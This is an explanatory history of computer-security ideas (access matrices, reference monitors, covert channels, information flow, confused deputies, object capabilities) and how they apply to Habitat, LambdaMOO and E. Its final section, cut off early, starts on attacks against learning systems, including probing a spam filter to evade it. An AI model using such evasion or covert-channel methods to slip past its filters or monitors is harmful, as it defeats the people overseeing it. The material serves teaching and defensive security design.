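# How Computer Security Concepts Transfer to AI Systems and Virtual Worlds

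## The security concepts and where they come from, 1971–1988

Computer security is the branch of computing that deals with who may use a computer and who may read or change the information in it. Much of its vocabulary dates from the 1970s, when many people had begun to share single computers and the owners needed to keep users out of one another's files. Designers have since applied that vocabulary to virtual worlds (from 1985), machine learning (from 2004), and AI agents (from 2022). A virtual world is a persistent simulated place that many participants share and can change. An avatar is the figure through which a person or program acts in that world. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, such as a web browser or an email account.

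### The parts of a security argument

Calling a system secure means little without saying whom it is secure against. A threat model is a statement of what needs protection, who might attack it, what they know and what they can do. LibreTexts' *Introduction to Secure Systems* counts anyone who breaks in on purpose as an adversary, including a team the owner hired to try. Slides from Microsoft (2016) present the other three parts of a security argument as questions: what the system is supposed to do (the security policy, or the rules for which actions and information flows are allowed), how it does it (the mechanism), and whether it really works (the assurance).

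The importance of the threat model became clear when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Until then, everyone using a machine had been cleared for the most secret information on it, so users were by definition not a threat, and guards, locks and protected lines kept outsiders away. The consultant James P. Anderson (1972), reporting for an expert panel in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, said this defence would fail under the new arrangement because a malicious user would already have permission to write and run programs, and could use them to attack the operating system. Manufacturers had designed their controls to contain accidents, and those controls were almost useless against deliberate attack.

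It is hard to establish that a system is secure. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder that became the field's common reference, called the prevention of all unauthorised use "a negative kind of requirement" because proving it means showing that every possible threat has an answer. Testing cannot show this. As far as Anderson's panel knew, the "tiger teams" that tried to break into systems of the period had succeeded every time, but the panel pointed out that even a failed attempt would have proved little, since it would leave the true state of the system unknown. Anderson therefore recommended that designers begin by naming the threats, then write a model of a system that resists them, refine the model into a design, and demonstrate at each stage that the design still agrees with the model. Mathematical proofs about working software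 of substantial size came much later.

### The access matrix

Access control means deciding which principal may do what to which object. A principal is a person, program or agent to which someone has assigned authority and responsibility. Butler Lampson's *Protection* (1971) reduced the many existing schemes to a single table, the access matrix, with a row for each principal (Lampson called it a "domain") and a column for each object. Suppose a company sells time on its computer. Alice is a customer, the compiler translates her source code into machine instructions, and a billing program calculates what she owes.

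| | Alice's output file | Statistics file | Billing file |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | read, write | none | none |
| **Compiler** | none | write | write |
| **Billing program** | none | read | read, write |

The column for the billing file is that file's access control list, which lets the compiler write, lets the billing program read and write, and does not include Alice. The compiler's row is a set of capabilities, one for writing to the statistics file and one for writing to the billing file. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names an object and grants the right to use it. The idea is older than the matrix, and Habitat Chronicles (2017) traces it to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn.

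Most cells in a real access matrix are empty, so systems store it by column, as access control lists, or by row, as capabilities, rather than as a whole table. In principle, both forms hold the same information, but programs request access differently. With access control lists, a program names the object it wants, and the system checks whether the caller may use it. With capabilities, the program presents a reference to the object, and holding that reference is enough to authorize access.

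That only works if programs cannot invent capabilities. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare uses the Unix operating system to show how a kernel (the core of an operating system) can prevent this. When a Unix program opens a file, the kernel gives it a small integer called a file descriptor. The kernel keeps a table of open files for each running program and looks the integer up there. A program can make up any integer, but it will match either a file the program already has open or nothing.

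The table also shows only the rights held at one moment, and principals can pass rights to one another. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether a user called O'Hara could ever get access to file X. Answering this requires checking O'Hara's cell, then whether O'Hara may change the permissions on X, then whether O'Hara may change who may change them, and so on.

### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

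Something has to enforce the matrix. Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, to a device or to another program, and set three requirements for it:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It runs on every access. If some programs may skip it, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same requirements.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody has grounds for saying that it works.

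Anderson assessed a commercial machine, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III, against these requirements. The hardware's bounds register resembled a reference monitor in that it kept each user's program inside its own stretch of memory, but it did not check every access. To read from or write to a device, a program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the bounds check switched off. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor did not solve the problem, because it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. Nor was the system safe from tampering, since several penetration exercises had already succeeded. Anderson thought that every other system on the market was open to similar criticism.

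The reference monitor is part of the trusted computing base, which consists of all the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security to hold. A component counts as trusted if its failure would break the security policy, whether or not there is good reason to rely on it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard layout, in which untrusted programs send requests across a boundary and the monitor on the other side consults the policy and grants or refuses each one. In an operating system, the boundary is the set of system calls, the fixed list of services that a program can ask the kernel to perform. The kernel depends on the hardware's memory protection, so the hardware is also part of the base.

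The trusted computing base can include more than its designers expect. Anderson wanted the compilers that produced the security code to be free of hidden "trap doors", or someone to check their output independently, because a doctored compiler could introduce a vulnerability even if the design was flawless. The US Department of Defense (1985) made the reference monitor and the trusted computing base central to its standard for evaluating computer systems, the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*. The standard's top division required a verified design.

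### Principles for systems with flaws

Hardly any system of the 1970s could meet Anderson's requirements, and Saltzer and Schroeder conceded that no one knew how to build a large system without flaws. They instead offered eight design principles to reduce the number of flaws and the harm each could do. They treated a violation of a principle as a reason to review the design, which might still be sound. Five of the eight come up repeatedly in later work on virtual worlds and AI agents.

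*Economy of mechanism* means keeping the design as small and simple as possible. Unlike ordinary bugs, a hole in a protection mechanism does not show up in ordinary use, because ordinary users do not attempt access they should not have. Someone has to find the hole by reading the code line by line, which is practical only if there are few lines.

*Fail-safe defaults* means that the system refuses access unless a rule permits it. The reason is that this makes designers' mistakes easier to notice. If they forget to permit something, a legitimate user is locked out and complains, whereas if they work from a list of prohibitions and forget one, an intruder gets in and won't report it.

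*Complete mediation* requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance, when designers are tempted to make exceptions. Saltzer and Schroeder also distrusted systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since.

*Least privilege* gives each program and each user only the permissions their task needs. "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (1975) gives the example of an airline whose reservation agents can make and cancel bookings but cannot print the passenger list, so a police request for the list must go to the right level of management. The principle limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens investigations, because fewer programs could have misused any given permission.

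*Psychological acceptability* requires an interface easy enough that people routinely apply the protection correctly. The interface should also match their existing idea of what they want to protect. This principle is in tension with least privilege, because finer permissions give people more to specify and more to get wrong.

### Confinement and covert channels

Least privilege limits what a program can access, but not what it does with the information it legitimately receives. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who must give confidential data to a service written by someone else. Confinement means preventing such a program from passing on information or acting outside set limits. Leaks to the service's owner are harder to detect than wrong answers because they usually leave the customer no evidence.

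Forbidding the service to call any other program would solve the problem, but hardly any useful program could run under that rule. Lampson's workable version lets a confined program call others if each is either confined or trusted. Nobody can confine the operating system, so it has to be trusted, but it gives the service a surprising number of ways to leak data. The service might write the data to a file that the service's owner will collect later, or encode a few bits in the bill, which the owner has to see.

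The most troublesome route is a covert channel, which Lampson defined as one "not intended for information transfer at all". His example was the service's effect on the machine's load. Suppose the service and an accomplice's program have agreed on a series of time slots. To send a 1, the service computes hard throughout a slot, and to send a 0, it waits for the disk. The accomplice's program times a task of its own in every slot, reading a slow run as 1 and a fast run as 0. Other users add noise, but suitable coding gets the message through reliably as long as the service affects the machine's speed at all. At one bit a second, a 128-bit encryption key would leak in little more than two minutes. No cell in the access matrix would stop this, because neither program touches an object that belongs to the other.

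Lampson's remedy was to let the customer dictate everything outsiders can observe about the service, including the bill and the system load, and to have the operating system enforce this by slowing the program down or generating dummy disk traffic. A less demanding alternative is to accept some leakage but limit its rate. In a 1975 paper summarised in Purdue University lecture slides, Steven Lipner replied that designers could close the other channels with little effect on performance, but that closing the covert ones seemed to carry an unreasonable performance penalty. Lampson offered only a plausibility argument, and doubted that any rigorous method would find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

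### Labels that travel with information

Information flow control addresses leakage by labelling data according to its origin or secrecy and restricting where it may go. Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) began from a weakness of the access matrix. Harrison and colleagues had just shown that the question O'Hara raises is undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure can determine, for every matrix and set of rules, whether a right will eventually leak. Denning looked for restrictions that would make the question easy to answer.

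Her simplest case has two labels, confidential (H, for high) and unconfidential (L, for low), and one rule: information may not flow from H to L. Denning writes A → B when information with label A may flow into an object with label B. Here L → L, L → H and H → H all hold, and H → L does not. A second symbol, ⊕, gives the label of a result that combines several inputs. L ⊕ L is L, and any combination that includes an H is H. If a program multiplies a confidential salary by an unconfidential number of employees, the product is confidential. In general a program may store a value computed from a₁, …, aₙ in an object b only if

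label(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ label(aₙ) → label(b).

If every single step obeys this condition, so does any sequence of steps, which is exactly the guarantee that the matrix lacks.

Information can also move without anyone copying it. For example, the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0" can reveal something about a confidential a through an unconfidential b. If b starts at 1 and a is 5, the assignment never runs and b stays 1, so anyone who reads b learns that a is not zero. Denning called this an implicit flow. To catch it, a checker must treat the condition's label as an input to every assignment that depends on the condition. J. S. Fenton had designed an abstract machine that did this during execution, by giving the program's current position a label that rose when the program entered a conditional and fell back when it left. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (1977) introduced a procedure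 for checking the program before it runs, simple enough for most compilers to apply.

Denning left covert channels such as the machine's load outside the model. A program can satisfy every label and still signal by its timing.

### Hardy's compiler

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy told what he called "a nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its compiler in a system directory named SYSX. The compiler collected statistics on how customers used the programming language and wrote them to STAT, a file in the same directory. To allow this, the staff had given the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory. Customers who ran the compiler could also name a file to receive debugging output.

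Tymshare's billing file, BILL, was also in SYSX. One customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler sent the operating system a request to open BILL for writing. The operating system opened the file because the compiler held the licence. The debugging output overwrote the billing information, which was lost.

Every access check worked correctly. In the matrix above, the compiler's row contains "write" under the billing file, and Alice's row contains nothing there. But the compiler was using its own authority to carry out Alice's request. A confused deputy is a program that an outsider can trick into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Hardy's compiler acted for both the customer and Tymshare, and it could not tell the operating system which of them a particular request was for.

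Hardy considered the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse file names outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse names in SYSX, but that directory had not existed when the programmers wrote the code, and some people had legitimate reasons to use it. It could refuse BILL by name, but then someone would have to update the compiler whenever another sensitive file was added. Least privilege suggests narrowing the compiler's licence to STAT alone. That would protect the billing file but not resolve the confusion, since a customer could still name STAT and destroy the statistics. Tymshare instead added a system call that let the compiler "switch hats" between its two authorities. Some applications soon needed more than two, and some needed authority over things other than files.

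Capabilities prevent this problem. The compiler holds a capability for STAT and uses it to write statistics. The customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler uses it to write the debugging text. Alice has no capability for the billing file, so she cannot give one to the compiler, and knowing the file's name is not enough to make the compiler write to it.

The MIT lecture treats this as one diagnosis among others. It calls the underlying fault ambient authority, meaning that the system allows a request if any of the running program's privileges permits it, whether or not that privilege was meant to be used for that request. A Unix designer might instead split the compiler in two, with an ordinary program to do the compiling and a small privileged one to record statistics, but any customer could then run the recorder directly and feed it false figures. Hardy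 was not a neutral observer, since he was senior architect at Key Logic, whose operating system KeyKOS used capabilities throughout. He gives no measurements to support his remarks that such systems were usually smaller than their rivals and performed excellently, though his argument about the compiler does not need any.

### What the concepts take for granted

All of this work assumes that programs stay fixed. Tymshare's compiler had the same instructions on every run, so an analyst could in principle read them and find each place where it opened a file. Assurance applies to a particular version, and Christodorescu and colleagues note that a change to the trusted computing base or its boundary requires a new assessment. An analyst has no such instructions to read for an AI agent, because the agent composes a new series of actions for each request.

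The concepts also assume that code and data are separate. In Anderson's matrix, "read" and "write" are privileges over data and "execute" is a privilege over programs. Later hardware can mark a region of memory so that the processor never runs its contents as instructions. Even the attack on Tymshare did not break this separation, because the compiler handled the file name as data and the compiler's own instructions did not change.

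Complete mediation, in Saltzer and Schroeder's account, requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. In Lampson's 1971 paper, the system does this inside one machine by putting the sending process's number at the front of each message, where the sender cannot alter it. If process 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the recipient gets 6389, 31, 45, 9. People at terminals could not be identified so simply, and Anderson's reference monitor relies on something else to authenticate every user at all times.

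Finally, somebody has to be able to write the policy down. The survey *Security Policies* says that the key points of a policy model typically fit on a page or less, and Denning's two-level rule fits in a sentence. The Air Force already had its rules in the military classification system, but Tymshare had no such rules to start from. When Hardy last wrote out the conditions for a program to open a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". Each new clause that allowed something had opened a hole in previously secure programs, and each new restriction had broken programs that people were entitled to run.

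## Access control in shared virtual worlds, 1985–2008

Tymshare's customers shared a computer, and protection was meant to keep their work separate. People join a virtual world to affect one another, so its designers have to decide which effects to allow and enforce that decision in software.

### Habitat and the untrusted player

Lucasfilm Games began developing Habitat, one of the first commercial virtual worlds, in 1985. Players connected through the online service QuantumLink with a Commodore 64, a cheap home computer. Each player steered an avatar through a cartoon world of about 20,000 linked scenes, where avatars could chat, trade, rob one another and fight.

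Habitat consisted of two programs. The frontend, on the player's computer, drew the current scene and turned joystick commands into requests. The backend, on QuantumLink's machines, kept the record of the world. For each request, it carried out the action, updated the record, replied to the player and notified everyone else in the scene. The backend was where Anderson would have put a reference monitor, with every frontend on the untrusted side of the boundary.

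Habitat's backend was not to assume that any data from a player's computer was valid, a rule that Morningstar and Farmer (1990) called the designers' "prime directive" in *The Lessons of Lucasfilm's Habitat*. The frontend ran on hardware the player owned, so the player could take the program apart and change it. Cheating this way in a single-player game affects only the cheater, but in Habitat it would have given one player an advantage that the others could not see.

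Habitat had no contests of joystick skill because the backend could not have verified the results. In an arcade-style gunfight, a hit depends on split-second timing, so the frontend would have had to work out the result and report it. A player could have altered the frontend to report a hit every time. The backend could not have followed the joystick itself, because players connected at 300 baud (roughly 300 bits a second) and the network delayed each packet by a tenth of a second to five seconds.

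The designers made a few exceptions to the rule. They let the backend trust the frontend where this made a feature much easier to build and they thought cheating would do no real harm. To exploit these exceptions, a player had to disassemble and study about 100 kilobytes of dense machine code. Some players did this and cheated in exactly the ways the exceptions allowed. Morningstar and Farmer do not say how many, but QuantumLink had warned them that some of its customers already did this with its regular software. Even without exceptions, the rule does not stop a player from using a program to send valid requests, as later game bots did.

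### Two levels of one world

Morningstar and Farmer distinguished a virtual world's "infrastructure level", the implementation that determines its physics, from its "percipient level", which is what users experience. They wanted players to have a great deal of control at the percipient level and none at the infrastructure level. They also advised operators to solve problems inside the world where possible, without using their special powers over the system.

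An event called the Dungeon of Death tested that advice. Two operators played killers named DEATH and THE SHADOW, with guns that killed in one shot instead of the usual twelve and wands that healed them. One evening the previous operator had forgotten to heal DEATH, so DEATH died in a fight. Dead avatars dropped whatever they were holding, and a player picked up the gun and left with it. Nobody had tampered with the software. The ordinary rule for dropped objects let the player take a gun meant only for the operators, and the gun worked for whoever held it, much as a capability does.

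The same thing had happened the night before. That night's operator threatened to cancel the player's account and got the gun back, but this upset the player and many friends, who thought the player had won it fairly. The second time, the designers stayed in character and threatened to come after the avatar. The player replied that DEATH could do nothing to an avatar who stayed in town, and they agreed on a ransom of 10,000 tokens (Habitat's currency), with a third avatar as go-between.

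In Lucasfilm's Habitat, a poll split players evenly over whether killing avatars was a crime or part of the fun. The designers compromised by allowing theft and gunfire only outside the city limits. Permission to shoot therefore depended on where an avatar stood as well as what it carried. The basic access matrix cannot express a condition based on location.

### The crystal balls

Each vending machine in Habitat had its own prices, and pawn machines bought goods back, normally at a discount. The designers mistakenly priced two items below their pawn value. Dolls cost 75 tokens in one machine and pawned for 100, and crystal balls cost 18,000 and pawned for 30,000.

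A new avatar started with 2,000 tokens, enough to buy 26 dolls. Pawning them would bring in 2,600 tokens, for a total of 2,650 with the 50 left over. If an avatar could carry any number of items, the eighth trip would bring the total to 19,725, enough for a crystal ball. Each ball would yield a profit of 12,000 tokens. After six more trips, buying as many balls as possible each time, the player would have 271,725 tokens.

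In rough outline, a couple of players discovered the prices and spent hours one night shuttling across town. By morning, at least three avatars had hundreds of thousands of tokens each, and the world's money supply had quintupled.

The rules let any avatar buy from a vending machine and sell to a pawn machine, so a reference monitor checking each sale would have approved them all. The designers needed a rule about whole sequences of trades, under which no round of buying and selling between machines should make a profit. A series of safe steps is itself safe under Denning's labels, but a series of individually permitted trades can still make a profit if the machines' prices differ.

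The operators found out from a daily status report, which measured the economy but did not track permissions. They first suspected a software bug and wrote to the two richest players to ask where the money had come from. The players answered that they had got it "fair and square" and would not say how. They explained after the operators pleaded with them, and the designers corrected the prices. The players later spent much of their fortune on treasure hunts for everyone else.

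### LambdaMOO: code that runs as its author

Only Habitat's staff could add new places and kinds of object, but LambdaMOO, a text-only world that the researcher Pavel Curtis maintained on a Xerox computer in Palo Alto, let users write programs for it. Rooms, things and characters were all objects in one database. Each object had properties, which stored values, and verbs, which were programs that the server ran when somebody typed a command or another verb called them. Because the same server ran strangers' code and held everyone's possessions, it needed a rule for whose permissions each verb would run with.

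*yduJ's MOO Lore Pamphlet*, a guide for LambdaMOO programmers by a user called yduJ, considers three people whose permissions a verb, or program, could run with: the person who issued the command, the owner of the object, and the author of the verb. Unix generally uses the permissions of the person who issued the command. If Alice uses the program `cat` to display a file, `cat` has Alice's permissions no matter who wrote it, so a dishonest author could hide instructions in it that damage her other files. LambdaMOO used the author's permissions, so a stranger's verb could change only what the stranger could already change, whoever ran it. Unix can also make a program run with its owner's permissions, through an exception called setuid, and yduJ suggests that Unix users think of every verb as setuid.

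The rule made sharing awkward. LambdaMOO users often built on one another's work by creating a "child" of an existing object, which inherited the original's verbs and properties. Each property had an owner, and three bits governed what others could do with it:

| Bit | Effect when set |
|---|---|
| **r** | Any verb may read the property |
| **w** | Any verb may change the property |
| **c** | In a child object, the property belongs to the child's owner |

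yduJ's example is a wind-up toy. Another user, Eiram, creates a child of it called Wind-Up Sushi. The message that the toy prints when it runs down has the c bit set, so Eiram owns the sushi's copy and can reword it. The property `wound`, which counts the remaining turns, is different. If it also had the c bit, Eiram would own it, and the verb that winds the toy, running with yduJ's permissions, would crash with a permissions error. yduJ therefore clears the c bit on `wound`. Winding now works, but Eiram cannot directly change a property of Eiram's own sushi.

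Setting the w bit would give write access to Eiram and every other program in LambdaMOO, so programmers rarely set it. Write permission on a verb was more dangerous because it let other users edit the verb's code, as Defender (1995) told programmers on a similar world. The edited code still ran with the original author's permissions, so whoever edited it could do anything the author could.

Authors usually solved this by providing a verb that changed the property on request. Like Hardy's compiler, such a verb had one person's authority and acted for anyone who called it, so it had to check its caller. The function `caller_perms()` returned the user whose permissions the calling verb was running with, usually that verb's author. A well-written verb for setting `wound` would go ahead only if that user owned the toy or had written the original.

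LambdaMOO also had a variable called `player`, which identified the person whose typed command had set the current code running. yduJ calls it "basically completely useless" for security, though it looks like the natural thing to check, and gives an attack that shows why. LambdaMOO showed text to a character by calling that character's `tell` verb, which the character's user could rewrite. Suppose an attacker adds a line to their own `tell` that calls the bonker, a toy that makes characters hit one another, whenever `player` is Bob. When Bob types a greeting, LambdaMOO delivers it to everyone in the room, so the attacker's `tell` runs and calls the bonker. The bonker checks `player`, which is still Bob, and makes Bob's character hit itself with a carrot.

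If the verb for renaming characters had relied on `player`, the attacker could have renamed Bob's character in the same way. `caller_perms()` would have returned the attacker, so a check on it would have refused the change. yduJ estimates that `player` is correct 99% of the time and wrong only when someone is trying to abuse the system, which is the only time a security check matters. Relying on `player` is safe only when a command calls the verb directly, with no other verb in between.

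The rule that code runs with its author's permissions protected users from strangers' code, but authors who offered a service to others had to write the access check by hand. Mistakes were most serious in verbs written by LambdaMOO's administrators, called wizards, whose permissions covered nearly everything in the database.

### The 1993 incident

None of these checks stopped a user from abusing others in LambdaMOO's busiest room one Monday night in March 1993. According to *A Rape in Cyberspace* (1993), a Village Voice article by a reporter who also used LambdaMOO, a man whose character was named Mr. Bungle ran a "voodoo doll", a program that printed sentences about other people's characters as though those characters were acting. He used it to describe two users' characters taking part in sexual and violent acts, in front of everyone present. Expelling him from the room did not stop him,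 because the doll worked at a distance. He stopped only when another user trapped his character in a cage that blocked the doll. One of the two users, a doctoral student in Seattle, later told the reporter that she had been crying as she wrote to the other residents about it.

The doll did not need the victims' permissions because it produced text on people's screens, which any user could do. LambdaMOO's permission bits protected what people owned in the database, but none controlled who could say what a character was doing. A designer could have reserved that right for each character's user. This would have disabled the doll, but users could still have typed abuse under their own characters' names.

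Users could defend themselves with `@gag`, which blocked another character's text from their own screens. Some argued that tools like this were a better answer than punishment, but gagging Mr. Bungle would have hidden the text only from his victims while the rest of the room could still read it, and nobody could gag him until some of it had arrived.

Only a wizard (an administrator) could delete an account. Four months earlier, the wizards had announced that they would no longer settle social disputes and would only carry out what the community decided, but the community had no procedure for making decisions. One victim asked for the account to be deleted, and within about a day as many as 50 users had supported the request, while about a dozen firmly opposed it. Around 30 people met on the third evening and talked for almost three hours without reaching a decision. A wizard who had been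 listening then deleted the account on his own initiative.

Curtis, who had been away on business, responded with a system of petitions and ballots whose results would bind the wizards. By December, after a dozen ballot measures, users had a command to eject disruptive guests and an arbitration system in which judges accepted by both sides could impose any penalty up to deletion. The wizards kept their technical powers, but users could now decide when the wizards should use them.

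Within days of the deletion, the man was back as a character called Dr. Jest. He had presumably obtained a new internet account, which LambdaMOO's registration program would treat as a new person. A petition to delete the new character quickly gathered 52 signatures but had not reached a ballot when The Village Voice published its article on the case.

### Electric Communities and E

Morningstar and Farmer had hoped that a later Habitat would let players build the world and would do without a central backend. They thought a central backend could support tens of thousands of users but not millions. They also saw that if part of the world ran on a player's machine, that player would have an incentive to change it to their own advantage. They thought that secure operating systems using public-key cryptography might solve this.

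Electric Communities, a Silicon Valley company founded in 1993, built a virtual world called Microcosm that had no central server. Each user's machine acted as the server for that user's objects (Crockford, 2001, *Communities.com Intellectual Property*). The company wrote most of Microcosm in E, its own extension of the Java programming language.

Electric Communities' white paper *The E Extensions to Java* describes what the company saw as wrong with Java's security. At the time, Java trusted all code from the local disk and distrusted all code from the network. When a program tried something dangerous, Java checked the chain of calls in progress and refused if any of the code in it was untrusted. A program that needed to do one privileged thing, such as reading a configuration file, therefore had to be on the local disk, where it could do everything.

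The E programming language controlled access through capabilities, which let a program send particular messages to particular objects. For example, to let an untrusted program add a limited number of records to a database, a programmer writes a small trusted object that does only this and gives the program a capability to send messages to it. E then needs no further check, because a program without the capability cannot send the message. According to the E white paper, the language cannot guarantee security on its own, and developers have to use it with care.

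Microcosm never had a player population like Habitat's. Crockford reports that its alpha test went well socially and visually, but that it ran well only on very high-end machines. The company had already replaced an early security component, the trust manager, because of performance problems, and it shelved Microcosm in May 1998. Microcosm failed commercially because it was slow, so its failure provides little evidence about whether capabilities would have kept order among thousands of inventive players.

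### The case for capabilities and the objections

In 2003, Miller, Yee and Shapiro's *Capability Myths Demolished* disputed three beliefs they considered common among security researchers: that capabilities and access control lists are equivalent, that capability systems cannot confine a program, and that capabilities cannot be revoked.

The belief that access control lists and capabilities are equivalent comes from treating them as the columns and rows of Lampson's access matrix. Miller and colleagues reply that the two differ in how rights change, which the matrix does not show. An access control list has to name its principals, which is practical only if they are few and stable, so real systems list user accounts. All of a user's programs then have the same rights. In a capability system, each running program, or even each object inside a program, can have its own rights.

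Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, a companion paper of the same year, show what this means with two Unix commands that both copy one file to another:

```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

When a user copies a file with `cp`, the command receives two file names. Because `cp` opens the files itself and the user might name any file, it needs all of the user's authority over files. When the user copies a file with `cat` through shell redirection, the shell opens both files and gives `cat` two file descriptors. Unix lets `cat` use the rest of the user's authority too, but `cat` would work just as well without it.

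The objection about confinement goes back to a 1984 paper by W. E. Boebert. Suppose Alice has a low security clearance and Bob a high one. Bob may read low files but must not write to them, as under Denning's two-level rule. Alice has a capability to write to a low file, and she stores it in that file. Bob reads the file, obtains the capability, and can then copy secrets into the file. Miller and colleagues answer that this works only if capabilities can be passed wherever data can. KeyKOS, E and most other capability systems keep capabilities separate from data, so Bob could read the data in the file but could not take a capability from it. Miller and colleagues concede that Boebert is right about systems in which a capability is a string of bits, like a password, though designers have found ways to avoid the problem there too.

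Dan Wallach and colleagues warned in 1997 that if two programs can exchange references, they can share capabilities without the system's involvement, so everyone who receives a capability has to be trustworthy. The reply is that a program cannot give another program anything unless it can reach that program, either by a direct reference or through a chain of other objects. This confines capabilities and ordinary messages, but Miller and Shapiro explicitly set covert channels aside, and programs could still signal each other through the machine's load, as Lampson described.

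Miller and colleagues suspect that the misunderstandings persist because people picture capabilities as keys. Anyone can copy a key and give it to anyone else. An object capability, the kind used in E, behaves differently:

| | Access control lists | Capabilities as keys | Object capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does naming a resource always convey the right to use it? | no | no | yes |
| Must a program select which right it is using? | no | yes | yes |
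| Does handing over a right require access to the recipient? | unspecified | no | yes |
| Can a resource hold rights of its own? | unspecified | no | yes |

The first two questions are relevant to confused deputies. A LambdaMOO verb automatically used its author's permissions when it changed a property, so the author had to remember to check the caller. With object capabilities, the caller passes the right along with the request, as in the remedy for Hardy's compiler. Miller and colleagues do not claim that this makes confusion impossible. A program that holds several capabilities and tries each until one works can still use the wrong person's authority.

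### Lending a sculpture

Suppose that Alice has made a sculpture in a shared world and wants a visitor, Bob, to be able to move it but not delete it. LambdaMOO's r, w and c bits cannot express this. A present-day successor has a separate permission for it, since DjangoMOO's *Permissions Reference* lists "move" alongside "write". That works for distinctions the administrators have thought of. With object capabilities, Alice can make the distinction herself by putting a small object in front of the sculpture:

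```
make_loan(sculpture):
    target = sculpture

    mover:
        on move(place):    if target is set, send move(place) to target
        on anything else:  refuse

    revoker:
        on revoke():       target = nothing

    return mover, revoker
```

This combines two patterns that Miller and Shapiro describe. One is a filter that lets only certain messages through. The other is the "Caretaker", a forwarder that its maker can switch off, which D. D. Redell published in 1974. The loan then goes as follows:

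1. Alice runs `make_loan`, sends `mover` to Bob and keeps `revoker`.
2. Bob sends `move(garden)` to `mover`, which passes it on, and the sculpture moves to the garden.
3. Bob sends `delete()` to `mover`, which refuses. He cannot send it to the sculpture, because he has no reference to the sculpture.
4. Bob asks his friend Ted to help and gives him `mover`. Ted can now move the sculpture too.
5. Alice sends `revoke()` to `revoker`, and `target` becomes empty. Bob and Ted still hold `mover`, but it no longer does anything. Alice's own reference to the sculpture works as before.

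Ajay Chander and colleagues had written in 2001 that revocation in such systems is "infeasible". They were literally right, since Bob still had `mover`, but Miller and Shapiro reply that this confuses permission with authority. Permission is what a program may do directly to the objects it holds references to, and authority is everything it can cause, including through other objects. Bob never had permission to act on the sculpture directly, but he had authority to move it through `mover` until Alice revoked the loan.

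Bob can also have more authority than Alice intended. Habitat had garbage cans for disposing of unwanted objects. If Alice's world has one that destroys whatever is put in it, Bob can move the sculpture there. He would have permission only to move the sculpture, but authority to delete it. Alice can make `mover` refuse any destination outside the garden, but she could overlook the need to, much as Habitat's designers overlooked a problem with their prices. She also has to ensure that the sculpture never responds to a `move` message by returning a reference to itself, which would let Bob bypass `mover` permanently. Murray, in *Analysing Object-Capability Security*, observed that researchers had done little adequate formal analysis of the standard patterns.

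Another long-standing objection concerns investigations. In 1984, Paul Karger and Andrew Herbert pointed out that a security officer needs to know who has access to a compromised object. A list of everything with a reference to the sculpture would include Alice and `mover`, but not Bob or Ted. Habitat Chronicles accepts that a capability system cannot show who has access, but replies that access control lists cannot either, because people share passwords. It suggests forwarders that record who received access and why, so that someone can be held responsible. This only partly answers the objection, because if Alice gives Bob a recording forwarder and Bob hands the same one to Ted, the log will show Ted's actions as Bob's. Still, Bob can give Ted only `mover`, whereas sharing a password would expose everything else in Alice's or Bob's account.

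All of this assumes that the machine's operator does not alter the code. The E language extended capabilities across machines whose owners distrust one another, but Miller and Shapiro describe the guarantees there as somewhat weaker than those within a single machine.

### Rights that depend on distance

*Discretionary Access Controls for a Collaborative Virtual Environment* noted that existing worlds typically offered only coarse protection, such as keeping unauthorised participants out of an area. It proposed finer control based on the traditional concepts of users and groups. Scheffler, Springer and Froehlich (2008), in *Object-Capability Security in Virtual Environments*, used object capabilities instead. They reasoned that where users create the content, they must also be able to define and exchange the rights to it.

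They added that access may depend on context, such as distance or an object's position in the scene graph, as well as on prior authorisation. A scene graph is the tree in which graphics software arranges a scene so that, for instance, a cup on a table moves when the table does. Their prototype let users, scene elements and autonomous actors exchange access rights anonymously while the world was running. It shows that the model can be built and suits ordinary tasks such as manipulating shared objects, but not that it would withstand players who disassemble the software.

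In the sculpture example, Alice could add a distance rule to `mover` so that it passes a message on only if the avatar is within five metres. But `mover` accepts messages from anyone who holds it, so she has to decide whose distance to measure. If `mover` measures Bob's, Ted can move the sculpture from the far side of the world while Bob stands next to it. If it measures the sender's, it has to identify the sender, which capabilities otherwise make unnecessary. It must also measure again for every message, since avatars can walk away. The position has to come from the server's record, because a player can alter a frontend to report any position.

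## Threat models for systems that learn, 2004–2025

Alice's five-metre rule would be a line of code that she could read and correct, whereas a machine-learning system works out its rules from examples. A statistical spam filter, for instance, compares messages people have marked as spam with messages they have kept, and weights each word by how strongly it suggests spam. Spammers write many of those examples, so they can influence what the filter learns. They can also send trial messages and see which ones arrive.

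At a spam conference at MIT in January 2004, John Graham-Cumming described an attack that uses trial messages. In "Bayes vs. Bayes", the attacker trains a private filter on the target filter's responses to these messages, then uses it to find words that will get spam past the target.

### Attacks on a spam filter

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, classified attacks on learning systems by three properties:

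- *Influence.* A causative attack alters the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and looks for weaknesses in the result, by probing it or analysing it offline.
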